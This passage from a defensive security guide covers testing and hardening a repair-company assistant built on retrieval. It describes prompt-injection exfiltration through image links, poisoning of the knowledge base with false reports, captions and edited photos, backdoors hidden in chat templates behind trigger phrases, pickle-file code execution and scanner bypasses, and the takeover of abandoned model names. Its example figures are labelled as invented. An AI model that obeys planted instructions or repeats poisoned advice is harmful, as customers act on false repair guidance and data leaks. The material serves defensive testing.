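A report can't add or reorder tool calls, even if the second model obeys it completely, because the program was complete before any model read the report. But a report can still affect the contents of the values that the program handles. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, and a hostile calendar entry can rewrite the email but can't change who receives it. If the repair program passed the order to the second model along with the reports, a report could make that model copy the address into its advice. To prevent this, either the program has to keep the order and the reports apart, or the code has to track where each value came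 from and block forbidden combinations. Microsoft is developing a system of the second kind, called FIDES. An instruction that the customer has unknowingly pasted into the question also remains a threat, because the first model reads the question.

The pattern requires extra model calls and reduces flexibility. If the assistant reads in a report that the right pump depends on the serial number, it can't then decide to look the number up. It has to ask the customer and write a new program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because its choice of actions seldom depends on a message's content. This is a judgement about the design, not a measurement, so the repair team should count how many tasks its own assistant completes.

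Simpler controls can go in first. A tool allow-list sets which tools the code will run in each situation and what inputs the model can give them. The order lookup should take no free text, and the ordering tool should accept only catalogue part numbers. Each tool needs its own test, because a general switch may not cover it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an office-software assistant that leaked documents through its tool for opening web addresses, even though an organisation had restricted web search. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that customers could still control this route only by limiting which applications and groups could use the assistant.

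Asking users to confirm an action works well for orders, because a customer who wants a pump expects to approve the purchase. It works less well when the requests are frequent, because tired or annoyed users stop reading them. It also can't protect someone who already believes a false report and wants the part it recommends.

For A5, the page should discard every image address that the model writes. If the advice needs a picture, the model can give the number of a stored photo, and code can build the address from it. A content security policy provides a second barrier if the page's code misses an address. Both protections have to work while the answer is still arriving. They also have to cover any staff screen that displays stored answers, or an employee's browser will send the request that they blocked in the customer's browser.

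### What the limits cost

One objection is that these limits remove what made the assistant attractive. A customer would like to ask one question about an order, a photo and a repair, and have the assistant handle all of it. An assistant that separates orders from reports will sometimes answer in two boxes or ask for a click that a less restricted one wouldn't need.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off. They doubt that general-purpose assistants can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and they recommend building for one application at a time. Their argument is convincing for a repair assistant, which has only a few kinds of task. Ordinary code can compare an ordered part number with the one in a report, so the customer loses little. The argument is weaker for a general office assistant, whose users want it to combine sources in ways its developers did not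 plan.

Measures aimed at the model have drawbacks too. For example, the Protect AI detector nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Preventing the page from loading outside images sacrifices much less functionality and is more reliable.

### A5 before and after

To measure what each control contributes, the team should add the controls one at a time and repeat the 200 runs after each addition, using the same reports and questions. The figures below are invented.

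| Set-up | Instruction reached the model | Answer held a link with the canary | Page tried to load that link | Canary arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 140 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Reports marked | 140 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside images blocked | 140 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Orders kept apart from reports | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fall from 21 to 5 links is evidence that marking helped, at least against these reports. The last column is weaker evidence, because a difference between 4 and 1 in 200 runs could easily be chance. With images blocked, the model followed the hidden instructions as often as before, but no data got out. With orders kept apart, the model might still write links to the technician's server. Those links would contain no order details, but they could contain whatever the customer had typed, such as a home address, which is a good reason to keep the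 image block as well.

Even if no requests reach the test server in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Testing the page directly can give firmer evidence. The tester writes four answers, each containing a different kind of image: an ordinary Markdown image, a reference-style image, an HTML image, and an image from the company's own store with a redirect added to its address. The tester sends each answer to the page twice, once whole and once in small pieces, as a live model would send it. None of these eight deliveries should produce a request to the test server. When the tester switches the controls off, every delivery that uses a direct outside address should produce one. If any doesn't, the test isn't working. Clickable links and order notes need separate tests, because blocking images affects neither.

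The team should then run its ordinary questions on the old and new versions and read the answers that got worse. Someone who knows the new controls should also get time to rewrite the hostile report. If a rewritten report produces more links but no canary arrives, this test does not block the release. If even one canary arrives, a rule has a gap, and the team should fix it and repeat the page test before spending more time on the prompt.

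## Testing the knowledge base for poisoned entries

A repair report can do harm without containing a hidden command. In A6, a technician's false advice ranks first in a search. In A7, a stored photo shows false evidence, such as a connector with its wires in the wrong colours. A filter that checks for instructions to the model will pass both, because they look like ordinary repair material. Withdrawing the ordering tool and blocking outside images won't help either, because the customer is harmed by following the advice.

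Harmful entries can come from writers with no hostile intent. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, note that Google's AI search summaries suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web pages. A technician who misremembers a part number can mislead customers just as someone who falsifies it can, and the same tests catch both errors.

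### Two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text has to meet. It must rank among the top k results for the question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

Suppose a customer asks why a dryer stops after ten minutes, and the assistant retrieves three passages. A technician has planted a report that begins by repeating this common question almost word for word, which gives it a high cosine similarity to the customer's query.

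| Entry | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted report | 0.91 | – | 1 |
| Genuine entry A | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| Genuine entry B | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Genuine entry C | 0.77 | 3 | 4 (not retrieved) |

The planted report only had to score above 0.77 to be retrieved. It also pushed out entry C, which may have held the only safety warning. Two more planted reports scoring 0.90 and 0.88 would push out A and B as well.

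A report containing only the question would score even higher for retrieval, but it would give the model no false answer to repeat. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one resembling the question and one supporting the false answer. They chose 100 questions from each of three public collections and planted five texts per question in knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Their standard system, which retrieved five texts and used Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions.

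They also tried attacks that met only one condition. The table gives results for Natural Questions, a collection whose knowledge base comes from Wikipedia.

| What the attacker planted | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false text alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false text | 96% | 97% |

On another collection, HotpotQA, the false text alone made up 99% of the retrieved entries, and the attack always succeeded. A check for reports that repeat a customer's question would therefore miss some attacks.

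These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and PaLM 2 received almost no genuine evidence because the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved only five. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a harder case for the attacker, who may plant only one text per question. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRA-RAG* that this attack makes the model treat the correct answer as outdated. An attacker targeting the repair assistant could submit a report claiming that a new service bulletin has replaced the manual. The team should include such a report in its tests, because technicians do write about real bulletins.

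### False captions and edited photos

An entry with a photo has more parts to falsify than a text-only one. If staff take the photos but technicians can edit the captions, an attacker with a technician's access controls only the text. Edemacu and Shokri (2026) tested this case in *Hidden in the Metadata* with an attack called MM-MEPA, which leaves the pictures unchanged and plants one false caption per question. To choose each caption, they had a language model write several, discarded those that fitted the picture poorly and kept the one closest to the question.

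The attack's highest success rate was 91.6%, using the SigLIP retriever with the BLIP-2 model on a collection called MMQA. Even without an attack, SigLIP found the right entry for only 15% of MMQA questions, so the planted captions had little competition. With the other three retrievers, success on MMQA ranged from 37% to 53%.

Some of the reported successes may also be coincidences. On the other collection, WebQA, SigLIP retrieved the planted caption for 11% of questions, yet the reported success rate with BLIP-2 was 25%. Edemacu and Shokri counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared in the planted caption, so a short answer could match even if the model never received that caption. A team can measure how often this happens by asking the same questions with nothing planted.

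In A7, the attacker supplies the photo. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, edited only one detail in a genuine picture. Many systems have a model write a caption for each picture and then search the captions. The caption usually describes the whole scene, so it can stay harmless while the edited detail answers a customer's specific question. For example, a caption might say "washing machine control board" and leave out the colour of the wire that the customer asks about.

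The system retrieved the edited picture for 89% of questions when GPT-5.4 wrote the captions and the search covered 1,000 general photographs from COCO, and for 72% when it covered 30,000. Systems that compared the question directly with the pictures were also vulnerable. Models given the edited picture gave the attacker's answer 70% of the time on average. The edited picture changed a model's answer 62% of the time even when the model had answered correctly without any picture.

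Across all the systems tested with 30,000 entries, the full attack succeeded between 40.16% and 65.40% of the time. The two conditions roughly account for these rates. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B retrieved 84% of the edited pictures from the COCO collection, and GPT-5.4 believed 70% of those it received:

0.84 × 0.70 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

GPT-5.4's highest full rate with direct picture search on that collection was 58%. A better retriever may therefore increase the risk, because it is also better at finding convincing fakes.

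Liang and colleagues counted only pictures that their software had edited successfully, about 73% of those it attempted. The background collections contained everyday photographs, so an edited picture probably had fewer close competitors than it would among thousands of photos of washing-machine parts. Colour changes succeeded 87% of the time and object replacements 83%, compared with 58% for changes in the number of objects and 54% for changes in layout, so the repair team should start with wire colours, indicator lights and swapped parts.

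These attacks on captions and photos require the attacker to know the question in advance. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that does not. (This is not the Yang group that tested perturbations across models.) The medical systems they tested use a patient's image to search for similar images with reports. Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings form tight groups. An attacker with a sample of similar data can find the centre of each group and alter a picture slightly so that its embedding lies near that centre, and therefore close to the embeddings of many future queries.

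The attack also changes the report attached to the picture, for instance by relabelling an acute finding as chronic. The researchers chose small shifts in judgement because models tend to correct obvious medical errors. They planted 40 entries, less than 1% of each knowledge base. With the CLIP retriever on one X-ray collection, a planted entry ranked first for 33% of queries and was among the top five for 76%. Across all tasks, performance fell by 8.78% on average.

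The repair assistant searches with the customer's question, so this exact attack would work only if the team added a search by photo. But a technician could apply the same idea to text by writing false reports about the most common faults.

| | Edemacu and Shokri | Liang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Caption or other text attached to a picture | Picture | Picture and its report |
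| Attacker knows | The question | The question | Similar data, but not the question |
| Retrievers | CLIP, FLAVA, OpenCLIP, SigLIP | Nine captioning models with one text retriever; CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding for pictures | CLIP, BGE-VL, SigLIP |
| Answering models | BLIP-2, LLaVA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5, LLaVA-Med |
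| Entries retrieved | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 in the main tests |
| Baseline | 29–60% correct with nothing planted | 84% correct with the genuine picture, 49% with none | The same systems with nothing planted; LIAR, an earlier text-only attack |
| Main result | Up to 91.6% success | 40.16–65.40% success | 8.78% average loss of performance |

The results in the last row are not directly comparable, so they don't show that false captions are the most dangerous and medical poisoning the least. Two of the results count answers that match the attacker's, while the medical result measures how much worse the system became at its job. The medical attack also had to work on unknown questions. The other two were written for particular questions, used different models and competed with different genuine entries. A repair team therefore needs rates measured on its own knowledge base.

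### Planting entries in a copy

The team should copy the index (the searchable store of embeddings) into the isolated test system, along with the documents, photos and captions behind it. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the whole set of test questions before planting anything, and store the retrieved passages and answers.
2. Submit false entries through every real contribution route: the report form, photo uploads, captions, edits to existing reports and the import of staff manuals.
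3. Label each planted entry in a database field that neither the embedding model nor the answering model receives.
4. Run the questions through the retriever alone, and count how often a planted entry is in the top k.
5. Put the planted entry into the prompt by hand, beside genuine passages, and count how often the answer changes.
6. Run the full system with one, three and five planted entries per fault.
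7. Delete the entries and check that they have gone.

Submitting test entries through the report form takes longer than writing them straight to the database, but it tests any checks in the form and shows which routes are open to an attacker. Edits need a separate test because a company may review new reports carefully but publish later changes to them automatically.

For A6, the false claim could be a real part number that belongs to a different fault, so that a script can search the answers for it. The control is a true report of the same length, submitted through the same route. If the control also makes answers worse, it may have pushed a useful passage out of the top k. The team should also count refusals. "Machine Against the RAG" describes an attack in which a single "blocker" document makes a system refuse to answer a particular question.

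An attacker can guess a common question but not every customer's wording. The team could choose 20 faults, write ten versions of the question for each, and base the planted entries on only one version per fault. In this invented example, the assistant retrieves five passages for each of the 200 questions.

| Entries planted per fault | Questions that retrieved at least one | False answers among those questions | False answers among all 200 |
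|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 (60%) | 30 (25%) | 15% |
| 3 | 150 (75%) | 90 (60%) | 45% |
| 5 | 160 (80%) | 120 (80% minus a few refusals: 75%) | 60% |

Planting more entries raises the retrieval rate only from 60% to 80%, but it triples the share of retrievals that lead to false answers, because planted reports replace the genuine ones. Limiting how many passages can come from one contributor would help this system more than slightly improving the retriever.

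For A7, the tester edits a photo of an appliance, attaches an accurate caption and uploads it to the test copy. The control is the unedited photo. As in the earlier photo tests, the tester should check that the edit is still visible in the resized picture, since a change to a thin wire may have disappeared. If the application writes captions automatically, the tester should also record whether the caption mentions the altered detail, because a reviewer who reads only captions can't find an edit that the caption leaves out.

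### Confirming that a bad entry has gone

Deleting the original report may not be enough to remove a poisoned entry. The application may also have split the report into several passages, each with its own embedding, and made captions and smaller copies of the photos. Unless each of these is stored with the original report's identifier, the team will have to look for them by hand.

After deletion, the tester should search the index for that identifier and repeat the questions that used to retrieve the report, both through the live path and in a fresh process with empty caches. If the application saves finished answers to common questions, it can keep giving the false advice after the index is clean. Old answers in open conversations can also carry the advice into the next prompt.

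The tester should then run the scheduled import and restore the latest backup in the test copy, since either could bring the report back. Having the import code check a list of deleted identifiers every time would prevent this. The team should record how long complete removal takes, since a customer may act on the advice in the meantime.

In a real incident, the team first has to find the bad entry. Zou and colleagues point out that checking retrieved texts after every wrong answer takes a lot of time because wrong answers have many other causes. Traces narrow the search and show the company which customers to warn.

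### Controlling who writes and what ranks

Restricting who can write to the knowledge base reduces the number of possible attackers. The part of the application that answers customers should have read-only access to the index. Technicians should be able to edit their own reports but not staff manuals or other people's reports, and an edited report should go through the same checks as a new one. These rules are deterministic controls, but they don't stop an approved technician from lying or an attacker from using a stolen password.

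Each entry already carries its writer's identity. This should be part of a source record that also shows when the entry arrived, how it arrived and who approved it. Code should fill in the record from the login session. The system must not give a report more authority because it contains the words "official manufacturer update". Xiang and colleagues treat rankings and timestamps as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them, so the date should come from the company's server.

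Human review before indexing can catch false advice, but only if the reviewer checks the facts. Yang and colleagues asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find altered reports among 200 texts. Their average F1 score was 0.09 when 2 texts were altered and 0.49 when 20 were. A score of 1 would mean finding every altered text and flagging no others. The test was very small, but it suggests that fluent false reports are hard to spot by reading alone.

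A reviewer at the repair company should therefore have the relevant manual page open beside the report. Reviewing 1,000 reports a month at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, roughly half of one employee's time. If that is too much, the company could review every report about electricity, gas or safety devices and leave the others out of the index until a trusted technician has confirmed them.

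Source-weighted ranking lowers the scores of less trusted entries. In the dryer example, suppose all three genuine entries are staff manuals. Subtracting 0.10 from outside reports lowers the planted one from 0.91 to 0.81, where it still ranks second. Subtracting 0.15 lowers it to 0.76 and keeps it out, but a technician could get it back in at 0.80 by raising its original score to 0.95. The same penalty would also hide useful reports from honest technicians.

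Reserving places is more predictable. If the code gives outside reports at most one of the three places, they can't take a second, however high their similarity scores. A planted report in that one place could still change the model's answer, especially if it says that the manuals are out of date. For advice about safety devices, the code should retrieve only staff manuals.

Duplicate checks can find someone who submits the same report many times. They are less useful when a language model rewrites each copy, and a strict check would also flag genuine reports of a common fault. Outlier checks look for entries unlike the rest, but the medical attack is designed to place its pictures near the centre of a group. The table shows how these and other defences performed.

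| Defence | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question before searching | Zou and colleagues | Success on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87% |
| Rephrase the question before searching | Edemacu and Shokri | The highest success rate fell from 92% to 87% |
| Compare each caption with its picture | Edemacu and Shokri | Genuine and false captions had similar scores |
| Remove entries whose picture and text disagree | Yang and colleagues | Queries with a planted entry in the top five fell from 76% to 58% |
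| Remove near-duplicate and unusual pictures | Yang and colleagues | The same rate fell from 76% to 73% |
| Remove near-duplicate and unusual texts | Yang and colleagues | The same rate stayed at 76% |
| Detect edited pictures | Liang and colleagues | The detector blocked 4% of them |
| Check automatic captions for attacks and false claims | Liang and colleagues | The check blocked 23% of the captions |

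Zou and colleagues also tried perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A threshold that caught most planted texts also flagged a large share of genuine ones. Caption checks did better against some other attacks because those attacks put the false claim in the text, so these checks are more promising for A6 than for A7. However, a fact-checker that relies on the web may find little about an obscure pump.

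### Answering from each passage and voting

Another defence asks the model to answer from each passage separately, then has code count the answers. A false report can't influence what the model makes of the other passages. With five passages, and assuming that every genuine passage supports the right answer and every false one supports the same wrong answer, the votes are:

| False passages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the false answer | Outcome |
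|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Right |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | False |

Real searches often return a passage that doesn't answer the question. If one of the three genuine passages in the third row is irrelevant, the vote is tied at two each. Xiang and colleagues state the general limit that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones.

Their system, RobustRAG, allows for correct answers that use different words. One version collects keywords from the separate answers and keeps those that appear often enough. For some questions, the researchers could prove that the system would answer correctly whatever a limited number of malicious passages contained. On the RealtimeQA dataset, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The researchers could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of questions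 with RobustRAG and for none with ordinary RAG. Their tests mostly allowed one malicious passage among ten. The guarantee matters because it holds even against attackers who know the defence, but it doesn't cover most questions.

Tan and colleagues criticise RobustRAG for needing many model calls. Their alternative compares groups of passages by their embeddings and looks for a cluster that contains more than half of the groups. If K is the number of retrieved passages, ε the number of planted ones and n the size of each group, the groups with no planted passage must form a majority:

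C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

Here C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. Eight passages form 56 groups of three. If one passage is planted, 35 groups are clean, which is a majority. If two are planted, only 20 groups are clean, so the condition fails even though six of the eight passages are genuine. If the groups are pairs instead, two planted passages leave 15 of the 28 pairs clean, so the condition still holds.

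The researchers report that this method cut the attack success rate to 1% and kept accuracy at 71% when 20% of the retrieved texts were poisoned. They argue that planting enough texts to break the majority would be impractical for an attacker. That may be true of a large encyclopaedia, but a technician can submit three repair reports in an afternoon. A voting system for the repair assistant should therefore give each contributor one vote, rather than each passage, and new accounts should have no vote until staff have checked their reports.

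Putting more passages into one prompt is different from voting. When Liang and colleagues gave the models three pictures at once instead of one, the attacker's success rate fell only from 71% to 63%. The other two pictures came from a general photo collection, so they probably had little bearing on the question.

Voting suits questions with short answers that ordinary code can compare, such as a fault code or a catalogue part number. It is a poor way to choose between repair instructions, and the majority may be wrong even when no entry has been poisoned. After a product recall, one new manual page could be right while four older reports give dangerous advice. A current staff manual should therefore overrule the vote, and a three-to-two result should send the customer to an engineer. The team can test the vote by planting one, two and then three reports with the same false answer, each from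 a separate approved account. If the false answer wins with only two, the genuine passages are not agreeing with one another as the calculation assumes.

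## Checking that the model files are the ones approved

In A8, someone replaces a file that determines how the model behaves. A false repair report reaches only the customers who ask about that fault, but a replaced model file can affect every answer while the prompt and the knowledge base look normal. For most of the other cases, the team can only estimate a success rate. Here it can determine whether the files on the server match the ones it approved. It is much harder to establish whether the approved files were safe to begin with.

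A bad file can do three kinds of harm, and a check that finds one kind may be useless against another.

| Harm | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The file runs code when the server loads it | A weights file copies the server's passwords | Refusing unsafe formats; scanning |
| The file changes the model's behaviour | A chat template adds an instruction whenever a customer names a certain brand | Comparing every file with the approved copy |
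| The genuine model was already compromised | The model learned a hidden behaviour from its training data | Behavioural tests, which often miss it |

Files can also change at several points between the publisher and the running model.

| Stage | How the files could change | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A thief uses the publisher's account | Signature and signer's identity |
| Registry | Someone takes over an abandoned account name | Pinned version |
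| Build | A script downloads the newest version, or converts the files | The company's own signature on the result |
| Storage | Someone with write access swaps a file | Read-only storage |
| Loading | The server opens a different file, or downloads a missing one | Verification at every start, with no outside network access |

### Files that run code when they load

Older PyTorch weights files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the saved object. One instruction in it can look up a function by name, and another can call that function with arguments stored in the file. Programmers need this for complicated objects, but whoever wrote the file chooses the function, and it can be one that runs operating-system commands. The commands run during loading, with the server's permissions, and may go unnoticed because the weights can still load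 correctly.

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a `weights_only` setting that limits a pickle file to a short list of permitted operations, and the usual advice is to turn it on. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run code even with this setting on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

Safetensors is a simpler format. The file starts with a list of the arrays it contains, giving the name, number type, shape and position of each, and the rest is plain numbers. Hive Security, a security blog, points out that the format has no mechanism for running code during loading. The loading library could still have a bug.

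The format does not protect the numbers, which an attacker can alter as easily as before, or the other files in the folder. An adapter from another supplier may still be a pickle file. Some models come with their own Python code, which the Transformers library runs if the operator turns on `trust_remote_code`. The repair company should leave that option off and choose a model that the library supports directly.

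Scanners such as PickleScan list the functions a pickle file would call and flag the dangerous ones, without loading the file. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed PickleScan. Versions before 0.0.21 did not treat Python's package installer as dangerous, and versions before 0.0.22 skipped pickle files with unusual extensions. Until 0.0.23, an attacker could damage a ZIP archive so that the scanner failed on it but PyTorch still opened it. Version 0.0.31 fixed another group of similar bypasses. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes malicious files compressed with 7z, a format the scanner did not unpack. It names no research team behind its counts of infected models, so those counts are less well supported than its account of the technique.

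Some of these bypasses worked because the scanner and the loader read the same file differently, which was also the weakness in vLLM's link checks. The team can avoid the problem by rejecting every pickle file, including those that pass a scan. If a supplier offers only pickle files, the team can convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine with no credentials and then delete the machine.

A safe weights format would not have stopped the best-documented repository incident of 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers copied the description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function named to look like a checksum test. That function downloaded a command from a public text-sharing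 site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and access keys.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of victims is therefore unknown, and popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe.

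On Linux, the command failed without an error message. The repair company's model server probably runs Linux, but the attackers could have stolen the password to the model store from a developer who tried the model on a Windows laptop. They could also change the downloaded command without editing the repository, so the script could do something new while every file's hash stayed the same. A reviewer therefore has to reject scripts that fetch further code, even if their hashes match.

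### Files that change the answers but leave the weights alone

Many people run models in GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and chat template into a single file. Volunteers often make these files from a publisher's original release. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) warned that an attacker could hide instructions in a GGUF file's chat template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that Fogel's report showed how little most users know about what their models receive, but did not demonstrate widespread exploitation.

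Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured the attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Let T(m) be the prompt that the genuine template produces from a conversation m, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ works like this:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

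T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When the trigger is present, the altered template puts the attacker's instruction before the developer's system prompt. Otherwise, both templates produce the same prompt, so testing the model's answers without the trigger cannot distinguish them. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

The researchers tested 18 models on factual questions, with a clean or altered template and with or without the trigger. They used 500 inputs for each combination. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to make plausible errors. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was used with the trigger, and changed by less than two percentage points on average in the other combinations. The wrong answers sounded reasonable, such as one model's answer that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become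 a doctor, instead of a priest. An attacker trying to harm the repair company could use the name of a rival's appliance brand as the trigger and a wrong part number as the error.

On AgentDojo, the attack made the Mistral-8B model carry out the attacker's task in 61% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Putting delimiters around untrusted text made no measurable difference, because the attacker's instruction does not come through untrusted text. Qwen3-8B followed the instruction only 19% of the time. In most of the failed attacks, it either focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues don't credit it with resisting.

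Fogel and colleagues added the trigger phrases themselves, so these rates describe what happens once a trigger appears, not how often real users would type one. The researchers also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners raised no warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe serialisation, and a template is ordinary text.

Before version 0.2.72, the llama-cpp-python library ran templates without a sandbox, so a maliciously crafted template could also execute code on the server (CVE-2024-34359). The update fixed this, but a template can still add a sentence to the prompt because templates are designed to add text.

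The simplest defence is to compare the template line by line with the publisher's. One person at a repair company can do this in a few minutes, because the company has one template of a few kilobytes and knows which lines its own developers changed. Fogel and colleagues think the comparison is impractical at scale, because many organisations customise their templates and every legitimate change would raise an alarm, but that is a problem for a registry with thousands of suppliers. The tester should also save an assembled prompt from the running server, since a server setting may override the template in the package.

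Changes to image preprocessing are easier to detect but just as simple to make. Suppose someone lowers the maximum image size from 16,777,216 pixels to 262,144. A 3,072 by 2,304 photo has 7,077,888 pixels, so the software now shrinks each side to √(262,144 / 7,077,888) ≈ 0.19 of its length. A 40-pixel-tall digit on the washing machine's display becomes less than 8 pixels tall. The assistant then misreads error codes, and the team may blame the model. A change to the resizing method could also bring back a scaling attack that the team had already tested for and ruled out.

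An adapter can change any of the model's answers while the main weights keep their approved hash. Its configuration file usually names the base model, and some loading code downloads whatever is currently published under that name. The team should edit this entry to point to its own stored copy of the base model.

Threat models also tend to leave out the embedding model, because it doesn't generate the text customers see. If someone replaces it, the new model's vectors for customers' questions no longer correspond to the stored vectors, and retrieval returns more or less arbitrary passages. In a subtler attack, someone could retrain the model so that its vectors for questions about one fault are close to the vector for a particular report. That report would then rank first even if its text contained nothing suspicious. The embedding model needs the same approval and checks as the vision-language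 model.

### Downloading from the right place

Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, such as "RepairLab/washer-adapter". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that fetched the model by name would then receive the new one.

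Loading a deleted model normally causes an error, which at least alerts the user. The danger is greater if the organisation first transferred its models to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and users have no reason to update them. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

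Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own computers, and gained access to the machines that ran the models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be taken over. Google has since begun daily scans for models whose authors have gone, but the researchers say the risk remains for anyone who fetches a model by name alone.

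The recommended safeguard is pinning, which means requesting one exact version. In the Transformers library, the `revision` parameter accepts a commit identifier, a long code that Git computes from the repository's contents and history. An attacker who recreates the repository can't in practice reproduce that code, so the download fails. A branch name such as "main" doesn't give this protection because it points to the newest version. The program usually loads the model, the processor and any adapter in separate calls, and each call needs its own pin.

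Better still, as Saraf and Balassiano also suggest, the company can download the files once, check them and keep its own copy. The running server then doesn't need to contact the registry, and the company is less exposed to a break-in at the registry. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but someone who controlled a registry could replace both a model and the hash displayed beside it.

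An attacker can also replace a private copy of a model. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's Python tools for Vertex AI. If the user didn't name a storage area for a model upload, the software generated a predictable name and did not check who owned the area. An attacker could claim that name from their own account, receive the victim's upload and replace the model. The Hacker News reports that version 1.148.0 fixed the flaw and that the researchers saw no exploitation. Pinning the download would not prevent this attack, because the swap happens after the victim has the right files.

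### Signing the package as a whole

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard for detecting such swaps. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer explain it in a June 2025 article for the Open Source Security Foundation, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The process is:

1. The publisher's software calculates a cryptographic hash of every file, commonly with SHA-256. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.
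2. It writes each file's path and hash in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and stores the result in a separate signature file.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature with the matching public key or certificate, and checks that it belongs to the expected signer.
5. It recalculates the hash of every file on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

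Suppose the repair company signs an approved package, and someone then adds a sentence to the chat template in the model store. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 7b1e… | 7b1e… | Yes |
| Weights, part 2 | d094… | d094… | Yes |
| `config.json` | 52fa… | 52fa… | Yes |
| `preprocessor_config.json` | a6c3… | a6c3… | Yes |
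| `chat_template.json` | e81d… | 309b… | No |

A script that checked only the weights would accept this package, since more than 99.9% of its bytes are correct. Manifest verification fails on the template. If the attacker also writes 309b… into the manifest, the manifest no longer matches its signature. The attacker could sign the new manifest with another key, but that signature, though mathematically valid, would belong to the wrong signer.

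Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the same principle with a model from IBM. Deleting only `config.json` from the signed folder caused verification to fail. The article also explains why signing each file separately is not enough. Someone could combine this year's weights with last year's template, and every signature would be valid even though the publisher never released the two together.

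A signature check is only as good as the signer identity the team specifies. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets people sign files without keeping a long-term key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the signer logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature, so a company can notice if an insider signs a release in its name. Anyone with an account can obtain a certificate, so a script that accepts any valid Sigstore signature would also accept an attacker's. IBM's instructions for its Granite models, which it still labels experimental, give the exact email address and identity provider to expect.

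IBM's command also skips two paths that hold Git's own records. That is reasonable, but anything in a skipped path can change without making the check fail. The repair team should keep its list of exceptions short and make sure the server never loads anything from the paths on it.

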